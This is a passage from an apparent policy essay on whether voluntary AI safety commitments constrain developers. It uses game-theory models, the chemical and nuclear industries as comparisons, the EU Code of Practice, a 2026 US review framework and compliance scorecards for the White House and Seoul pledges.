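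For a promise to constrain a powerful actor, the actor has to lose more by breaking it than it gains, but that loss need not match the harm to others. A company that saves $10 million by skipping a test it promised to run may expose the public to $10 billion in damage. That damage doesn't affect whether the company keeps its promise unless a court, an insurer or someone else makes the company bear part of it.

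Reducing what an actor gains by breaking a promise can work as well as increasing what it loses. Downs and colleagues, who argue for enforcement throughout their article, concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But they add that policymakers know little about how to bring about such changes. In AI, reducing the time and money that safety work takes is at least one fairly clear way to do it. A company has much less reason to skip a test that takes an afternoon than one that delays a release by a month.

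### Conditional commitments and the fear of acting alone

A company may be willing to hold back only if its rivals do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this kind of situation in a two-player game. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved the player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

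The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that risk-seeking people would play less safely. The data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, but that result was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis accounted for the player's first move. The players were not executives, and the risk fell on them instead of the public. Still, the link to the rival's previous choice suggests that a promise by one rival can affect the conduct of another.

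A conditional commitment is a promise to act if a stated event occurs or if others do the same. Schelling pointed out that the second kind is both a promise and a threat. A developer that says "we will pause if you pause" promises not to take advantage of the other's restraint, and threatens to continue if the other continues, so that the other gains no lead by refusing. If a rival breaks the agreement, the developer holds back alone only until it finds out, so its main exposure is the delay in detecting a breach.

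Leaders of AI companies have made offers of roughly this form. Whether the rivals can keep to such an offer depends on how often they expect to face each other again.

### Rivals who can retaliate

Consider two rivals that both promise to develop AI safely and then decide in every period whether to keep the promise. Four symbols describe their situation:

- R is what each gets per period when both keep the promise.
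- T is what one gets in a period when it breaks the promise while the other keeps it.
- P is what each gets per period when both break it.
- δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit of payoff in the next period. It is lower if the rivals are impatient or if the contest might end soon.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Each rival keeps its promise until the other breaks its own, and then never keeps it again. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation, or a "grim" strategy.

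A rival that always keeps the promise gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it breaks the promise now, it gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the invented values T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. If T rises to 30 and nothing else changes, the threshold becomes 24/28, or about 0.86. Suppose the actual discount factor is 0.8. Keeping the promise is then worth 30 in total, while breaking it is worth 18 when T is 10 and 38 when T is 30. The promise therefore fails once T, the reward for moving first, exceeds 22, even if neither rival has become more impatient or less honest.

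If more capable AI brings larger rewards to whoever develops it first, that alone may lead companies to break promises later that they keep today. Downs and colleagues found a similar limit in a model of tariffs, where deeper cuts create a greater temptation to cheat. The parties had to threaten two periods of punishment to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, and even the threat of endless punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

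The model makes several assumptions that may not fit AI:

1. Each rival can see a breach. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI developers could carry out training runs covertly and that outsiders may be unable to say which capabilities are dangerous until after someone has developed them.
2. There is no known final round. If both rivals know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by breaking the promise in it. Each can foresee this and has a reason to break the promise one round earlier, and the same reasoning carries back to the start. A race in which the first to reach some level of AI wins for good has such a final round.
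3. There are few players. With many, it is harder to tell who broke the promise and harder to agree on a response.

Permanent retaliation also has a defect that matters more in AI than in trade. The punishment is that everyone abandons safe development, which the promise was meant to prevent, and much of the harm falls on the public. The rivals suffer too, so after a breach both would be tempted to forgive it and start again. If they can foresee this, the threat is not very convincing to begin with.

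Penalties aimed only at the violator avoid this problem. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers may offer each other a pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both accept, and a developer that refuses may take risks without punishment. If a developer signs and then works unsafely, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down, and a partner that does this also loses some speed. In the model, pledges led to better outcomes than punishing all unsafe work, even though some developers could sign in bad faith.

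That result offers little support for promises without sanctions. The model's pledge is optional to enter but carries a heavy penalty for breaking it, and the main AI commitments of 2023 to 2026, also optional, name no penalty. The model also defines a better outcome only by the racers' own payoffs. By that measure, if unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the racers as a group are better off working unsafely whenever the risk of disaster is below about 33 percent. Members of the public might see such a risk very differently.

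Another possible penalty is exclusion. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary intermediary that would arrange for AI companies to share data and computing power, and would spend its fees on alignment research. A company that bypassed the intermediary would save one fee but lose access to later deals, a penalty that no state would have to enforce. Kapelko argues that this threat would work because there are few leading companies, so they would notice a breach and expect to deal with one another again. However, the argument assumes that the deals are worth far more than the fees, and competition law may limit agreements between rivals to exclude another company.

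### When a disaster would hit every rival

In the simple model, the rival that breaks its promise enjoys the prize. That may be wrong if unsafe AI could cause a disaster that ruins its maker along with everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh model this possibility with two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or grows as that firm gets further above the threshold.

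Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is ahead may wait for safety and its rival to catch up, after which both firms advance only as fast as safety does. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. At intermediate risk, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable.

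One of their numerical examples falls in the intermediate range. For two equally advanced firms at the safety threshold, pacing together forever is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, while racing forever is worth about 0.34, so both would prefer to pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing immediately. Each firm races because it expects the other to race, not because it is greedy or careless. A credible conditional commitment could move both to the better outcome without a court to enforce it, because each firm would then do best by pacing as long as the other did.

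Secrecy makes pacing agreements harder to sustain. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, for example because the rival uses its newest models internally before releasing them. A firm that breaks the agreement can then build a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing fails if the delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators, such as METR, who work inside a company and can report on models it has not released.

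The model gives more reason for hope than the formula for permanent retaliation, but it depends on the firms knowing the risk and agreeing about it. A firm whose chief executive thinks disaster very unlikely will behave as it would in the low-risk case, whatever the true risk. Pacing can also come too late. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leading firm does better by racing on, because it would otherwise have to wait a very long time while the danger continued.

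### The argument that voluntary instruments cannot constrain the powerful

A sceptic can put these conditions together into an argument against relying on voluntary commitments at all:

1. An instrument constrains an actor only if breach costs the actor more than it gains.
2. Optional, revocable and non-binding instruments attach no outside penalty to breach.
3. Any cost must therefore come from informal reactions, such as lost trust or departing staff, and powerful actors can absorb or avoid these.
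4. The gain from breach rises as AI becomes more capable.

If all four are true, voluntary instruments fail to constrain powerful actors now and will fall further short later. The first three would be enough for the claim about the present.

The first premise treats a company as a single actor that weighs costs and benefits. The best evidence against this premise would be a developer that kept a promise it could have broken secretly and profitably. Outsiders would rarely learn of such a case, although internal documents might come out in a lawsuit. The premise would also look weaker if Chayes and Chayes's argument held for AI companies. Suppose auditors found that companies missed most of these safety tests because instructions were unclear or trained staff were lacking, and that they ran the tests once those problems were fixed. The promise would then have changed what companies did without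 any threat of loss.

California's act counts against the second premise because it attaches an outside penalty to breaking a company's own safety framework. A sceptic can answer that the statute constrains the company and the promise only supplies the wording. In either case, the penalty may be too small to change what a company does. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the act's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the threat of a penalty led a company to delay a model it wanted to release.

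Arms control offers some support for the third premise. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected. Chayes and Chayes also note that sanctions usually work better against weak countries than against strong ones. On the other hand, a large AI company has more customers to lose than a small one, and it may depend on a few hundred researchers who are hard to replace. The premise would be much weaker if a leading developer broke a promise, lost staff or contracts as a result, and then reversed its decision. The reversal would have to make the company give up something of value, rather than just apologize or make a new promise.

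*The Tragedy of Productivity* gives the fourth premise theoretical support. Under the paper's stronger conditions, the only stable outcome is for everyone to accelerate, even though all would be better off if all held back. Under its weaker conditions, acceleration is stable, but other outcomes may be too. Fudenberg and Koh's model counts against the premise in some cases, because greater capability can bring greater shared danger and so make racing less attractive. If competitors matched each new model within weeks, that would also be evidence against the premise, because being first would be worth little and developers would gain little by skipping a safety test to get there. The same would be true if developers slowed down as their own tests revealed more serious dangers. Before crediting a promise with the delay, one would still have to rule out other causes, such as a shortage of processors.

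## Optional entry: who signs and who stays out

An optional promise covers only the companies that accept it, and each company decides with its own interests in mind. Those that join therefore tend to differ from those that stay out even before the promise has any effect, a pattern social scientists call selection.

When signing is optional, the companies that sign may behave better or worse than those that don't. A company that already does what a commitment requires can sign with almost no extra effort or expense and get some credit for it. A company with a poor record may also be keen to sign, because regulators and customers who cannot inspect it may take membership as a sign of good conduct.

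Either kind of selection can make a comparison between members and non-members misleading. Suppose members of a safety programme average two serious incidents a year and outsiders average six, but the same companies also averaged two and six in the year before anyone joined. The programme prevented no incidents, although comparing the two groups would suggest it prevented two thirds of them. Suppose instead that the worst performers joined and cut their incidents from ten to seven, while outsiders stayed at five. The members still look worse than the outsiders, although the programme may have helped. Comparing how much each group changed is safer, but it works only if both would have changed equally without the programme. They might not have, because a company with a very bad record may have easy improvements left that a careful one made years ago.

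Outsiders can also gain from the members' restraint. Suppose each of ten AI companies can spend 3 on safety work that preserves public trust in AI worth 1 to each of the ten. The total benefit is 10, but the company that spends the 3 gets only 1 back. It does better to stay out and benefit from the trust the others preserve, which economists call free-riding. Joining is worthwhile only if it also brings the company a private benefit, or spares it a loss, of more than 2.

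### Responsible Care: members without sanctions

In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The leak killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of other chemical companies. In the late 1980s the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes covering areas such as pollution prevention and emergency response. The association required its members to take part, but companies could choose whether to join the association. In the programme's first decade, the association had no explicit penalty for members that neglected the codes and did not require outside certification.

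Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic release figures that US law requires plants to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but because emissions were falling across the industry, a member could still truthfully report progress.

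Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a similar result using a method designed to separate the effect of membership from a company's reasons for joining. In their data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than half. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, Responsible Care mainly helped companies do what was already in their interest.

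Sanctions may also affect who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found signs that dirtier firms are drawn to programmes that cannot credibly punish them. The chemical association has since required its members to hire outside certifiers, so the early findings apply to the older version of Responsible Care. Most AI commitments are more like that older version, since they also began without penalties.

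### INPO: when nobody can afford to stay out

US nuclear operators founded a much stricter club, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every utility that ran a nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close them all. An operator that free-rode on the others' caution would therefore endanger its own business.

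INPO inspected and graded each plant, using teams that included staff on loan from other utilities. At a closed meeting each year, INPO's president showed the utilities' chief executives how their plants compared. An executive with a badly graded plant had to face colleagues whose companies that plant put at risk. The industry's mutual insurer also required INPO membership and considered the grades when setting premiums.

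Peer pressure failed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's leaders a damning assessment, and the top two executives soon left. Rees treats the regulator as an essential part of the system because its power to close plants allowed INPO to be informal and confidential.

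Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from an average of about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for safer operation, but he relied on a case study based on interviews and documents, and the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period. Because membership was universal, self-selection can't explain the improvement, but there are also no non-members for comparison.

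AI companies have some of the same reasons as nuclear utilities to fear one another's accidents, as the reaction to the Hugging Face hack suggests. But most nuclear utilities at the time were regional monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and researchers. They also have no common insurer that would refuse to cover a company that didn't join.

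### The EU code: optional to sign, with binding law behind it

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is optional. It helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, a binding law whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Companies that don't sign the code must still follow those rules.

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. They cover, for example, documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on a model, and a policy for respecting copyright in training data. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers that sign this chapter have to write a safety framework, assess and reduce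 severe risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. Signing doesn't give it immunity, but the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and may take their commitments into account when setting fines. The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would work with signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code instead of treating them as having broken their commitments.

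A developer that refuses to sign has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission suggests that the developer compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the developer may receive more requests for information. It therefore has the same legal duties as a signatory but lacks a simpler way of proving that it has met them. This leaves much less room for free-riding than Responsible Care did.

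About two dozen companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others were small European firms with no model near the systemic-risk threshold, so the most demanding chapter was irrelevant to them. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how much restraint the code produced.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the code harmful to innovation and objected especially to the copyright chapter. xAI therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused the whole code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were also missing from the first list.

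A company can object to a text for legal reasons and still do the work it describes, so Meta's refusal doesn't establish that its models are less safe. Meta signed the White House, Seoul and Joint Commitment texts, which have no legal force and which no regulator enforces. It may have turned down this code because of the consequences of breaching it, since a regulator will use the code to judge the company. Meta's explanation, that this code in particular was badly written, fits the same facts.

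The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $200 billion, roughly Meta's size, the maximum fine would be about $6 billion. As of late 2026, it is too early to know whether refusing to sign has left Meta worse off, because these powers are only a few months old and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

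### Paying companies to join

The EU code makes compliance easier to prove. A more generous scheme would give members legal protection that outsiders lack. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed one for the United States. It uses tort law, under which people can sue those who wrongfully injure them or damage their property:

1. A legislature creates a public commission, which licenses private bodies to oversee AI developers.
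2. A developer may choose one of these bodies and submit to its standards for safety and security, with an audit once a year.
3. In return, people harmed by someone who misused the developer's model cannot sue the developer in tort.
4. The private body can end a developer's protection if it fails to comply, and the commission can take away the licence of a negligent private body.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified company's model to defraud thousands of people. The victims could sue the criminal, but they could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer also wouldn't be protected if its own unreleased model escaped from a test and did the damage. Consumer protection and civil rights law would not change.

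Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers are generally not liable for what criminals do with them. He also argues that judges and juries with no particular expertise would otherwise set the first real standards for AI. The comparison is weaker for a model that can give a criminal detailed technical help, since a power company provides no such help. This difference also helps explain why Ball attaches conditions to the protection.

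The value of the reward depends on how much developers fear being sued. Few will join if courts are lenient, because the protection is then worth little. Strict courts would lead many to join, but victims would give up more. Selection could appear here as well, because the developers most exposed to lawsuits have the strongest reason to seek protection, and some of them may be exposed because they are careless. The scheme then depends on the audits to keep careless developers out.

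Those audits have to contend with regulators' incentive to be lenient. If developers choose their regulator and regulators depend on them for income, a lenient regulator can attract more clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage securities similarly chose and paid the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

Ball wants several private bodies anyway, so that they will try different methods and keep down the cost of compliance. He answers the objection with a collective penalty. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient regulator, and B's badly supervised model causes a major disaster. The commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and both companies then lose their protection. A company that foresees this has a reason to avoid a lax regulator, and even to care about how well its regulator supervises other companies.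 This is a little like INPO, where each operator depended on the others.

Ball calls this "a blunt instrument", and its bluntness may be a weakness. If the penalty would strip several leading developers of protection at once, the commission might hesitate to use it, and developers could count on that hesitation. The penalty also works best after visible harm. If a lax regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, they will most likely get decades of easy certification before one occurs. The commission would have to catch the problem earlier through its regular audits of the private bodies, which requires public expertise that Ball thinks government would struggle to build up.

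The proposal includes ways to limit what the public gives up. Lawmakers could end the protection above a certain number of deaths or, for example, $500 million in property damage. Or they could replace immunity with a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Ball accepts that some companies might then decline to join because the protection would be weaker.

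By June 2026, Ball had added eligibility to sell to the government to his proposed rewards, according to *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Companies certified by government-approved auditors would get this as well as protection from liability. The added reward could make the scheme much harder to refuse for companies that do a lot of business with the government.

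### The voluntary review of June 2026

The US government chose a scheme with no such legal reward. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" that will also get early access.

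In the order, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, though many news reports say they come before public release. If a company gives those partners a model three weeks before the public launch, the government could see it more than seven weeks before the launch.

The White House order adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company can decline the review without breaking any rule in the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that joins could not rely on it in court if the review took 45 days instead of 30.

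On 3 August, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House had met its deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the test and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

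The next day, officials briefed a group of companies on the framework, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Companies that weren't invited learned nothing about the terms, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework had still not been released on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

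Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models, whose developers have not released the weights, if they have "state-of-the-art" abilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. Joining could therefore disrupt the work of a company that uses its newest model to write code and do research, since it might have to work without the model for up to a month.

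These rules determine who can take part as well as who wants to. The framework leaves out open models, and Axios expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems too. Exclusion spares them a review, but it may not be an advantage. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. People in the industry also raised the concern with Semafor that a company may hesitate to volunteer for terms it has never seen. By September a left-right coalition wanted the framework published, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read it were the big ones.

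Some of the most important outsiders have no reason to join. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the US government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba release capable open models. If American companies delay releases for review, these rivals gain time, much as a free-rider benefits from the members' restraint.

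### When the host is also a customer and a regulator

The US government invites companies to the review, but it also buys AI and can restrict its sale. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company withdrew both from general use. The department lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

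On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government had asked for the limited release and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The general release followed on 9 July. Because Altman disclosed the original plan, outsiders can tell that the request changed the company's conduct for about two weeks.

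The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the review is voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) had praised the order's voluntary approach on the day it was issued, but warned that the review could become gatekeeping that favours established companies.

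The Center for American Progress goes further, saying the administration punishes companies that don't comply with its requests. The export controls are weak evidence for that. The framework did not exist on 12 June, so the controls cannot have been a penalty for refusing it, and the Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. There is stronger evidence that companies now have reason to fear refusing. Two weeks after a competitor lost access to its market, OpenAI agreed to a delay it did not want. The order's ban on mandatory licensing gives companies little protection, because it applies only to the section on frontier models and another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls.

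The government can also influence companies less visibly, through its purchasing. *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of the cybersecurity framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published in 2014 as voluntary guidance for private companies. In 2016, officials rebuilt the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework, and in 2017 an executive order required the agencies to use it or risk their technology budgets. The framework then spread to companies through government contracts. Ohio, Utah and other states later rewarded companies that followed recognised standards such as this one with a defence against lawsuits over data breaches, similar to the reward Ball proposes.

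For most private companies, using the cybersecurity framework is still optional. A company without government customers loses little by ignoring it, but a contractor that does so may lose its main source of income. Liu contrasts the framework with the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012, a voluntary code that was meant to become law. Industry thought the 2015 draft bill went too far, consumer groups thought it had too many loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. The government was not a major customer of companies such as Facebook, so it could not use its purchasing power to press them to adopt the code. AI developers do want federal contracts, partly because these help them win other customers.

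A programme is optional to the extent that a company that refuses to join is no worse off than if the programme did not exist. Under Ball's proposal, a developer that stays out keeps its present legal position and forgoes only a new benefit. Declining the federal review would carry a penalty, even though it breaks no rule, if the developer lost contracts it would otherwise have won or faced export controls that a cooperative rival with a similar model avoided. The Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a separate contract dispute, gives companies some reason to expect such a penalty. The best evidence that the review is optional would be a leading developer that openly declined it, released its model on schedule and kept its government contracts.

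## No legal force: what companies did with promises they could break

Breaking a non-binding promise is not in itself illegal, so courts produce little evidence on whether companies keep such promises. Researchers, campaigners and journalists have had to collect it themselves. Their findings are less conclusive than the precise scores make them look, because most of the evidence is documents the companies chose to publish.

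### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight promises of 2023. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. The researchers used documents available by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

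Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the scores involved a fair amount of judgment. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement. For example, the White House text doesn't specify how much a company has to do to protect children.

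The average score was 53.3 percent and the median 50 percent.

| Company | Signed | Overall score | Score for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 67% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 0% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | 0% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | 0% |
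| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | 0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% | 100% (but see below) |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | 0% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% | 0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% | 0% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | 0% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 0% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 0% |

The paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its detailed scores give Palantir full marks for protecting weights, but its text lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero and gives it an overall score of 37 percent. As a result, the abstract reports an average of 17 percent for protecting weights, while the results section reports 22.9 percent. The text also gives Scale AI 37 percent instead of 40. The table above uses the detailed scores because they match the overall average of 53.3 percent. With either figure, protecting weights has the lowest average of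 the eight promises.

#### Why early signatories did better

The July 2023 signatories scored 69.0 percent on average, and the September 2023 signatories 44.6 percent. The six highest scores all belonged to members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for sharing safety practices. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, though the July group had slightly longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its companies' business practices fitted the promises better.

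If so, the gap is another case of selection. The White House first approached the companies building the most capable models, and several of them already had staff working on the risks. These companies' high scores may mostly reflect what they were doing before they signed. Some of the later signatories barely develop models of their own, so a promise to secure model weights is a poor fit for them.

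The scoring treated such mismatches unevenly. Eight of the companies got full marks on the four watermarking indicators because they make no models that generate audio or images. That helped make watermarking the highest-scoring promise, with an average of 92.2 percent. Leaving out those 32 points would lower the study's overall average from 53.3 to 50 percent.

#### What a zero means

Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights very well, tell nobody, and score zero despite keeping its promise. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief.

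This excuse is only partly valid, because a company can reveal that it has a programme to detect insider threats without explaining how the programme works, as Anthropic did. OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that they keep models in a secure research environment and control access to it. Companies have less excuse for their low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which averaged 34.4 percent. Such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that doesn't disclose one either has none or has one that hardly works.

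A point is also weak evidence of how a company behaves overall. The researchers chose to reward constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

Some points are also weak evidence that the promises had an effect. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. They had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. Companies have less commercial reason to give such access, so it is better evidence of restraint, though the agreements may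 have had causes other than the 2023 promises.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The main promise from the Seoul summit is easier to check. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A signatory that published nothing by then broke the promise, whatever it was doing in private.

Sixteen organisations signed in May 2024, and four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK and Republic of Korea governments added these four to the official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

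Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul commitments came out, so they had to do little more than keep them up to date to meet the promise. Naver and Magic published theirs later in 2024. In the first ten days of February 2025, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks, and xAI published a draft. METR's list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies* (about March 2025), also includes Nvidia's.

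Five companies in three countries finished the same kind of document in the same few days of February. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary AI promise changed what companies did, because it is hard to think of another reason for the timing. But this shows only that the deadline produced documents, and a company can write one without changing how it tests or releases models.

xAI's draft came with a deadline of its own for the final version. The company missed it, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported in May, and published the final framework in August 2025.

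METR's list named six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two more were borderline. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counts differ because of these borderline cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) named the same six companies as METR, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (late 2025) reported that eight of twenty signatories had failed to publish a framework, including all three from China.

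Companies did worse on a stricter test. In February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) checked whether they had done everything the Seoul text asked for, such as setting thresholds. It found that most of the original sixteen had not, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something.

Some of the companies that never published a framework have partial excuses. Inflection largely stopped competing to build frontier models in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Mistral has signed the EU code, under which developers of the most capable models give a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. Mistral could therefore satisfy its regulator with an unpublished framework, but that wouldn't fulfil the Seoul promise.

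### Grading the text of a policy

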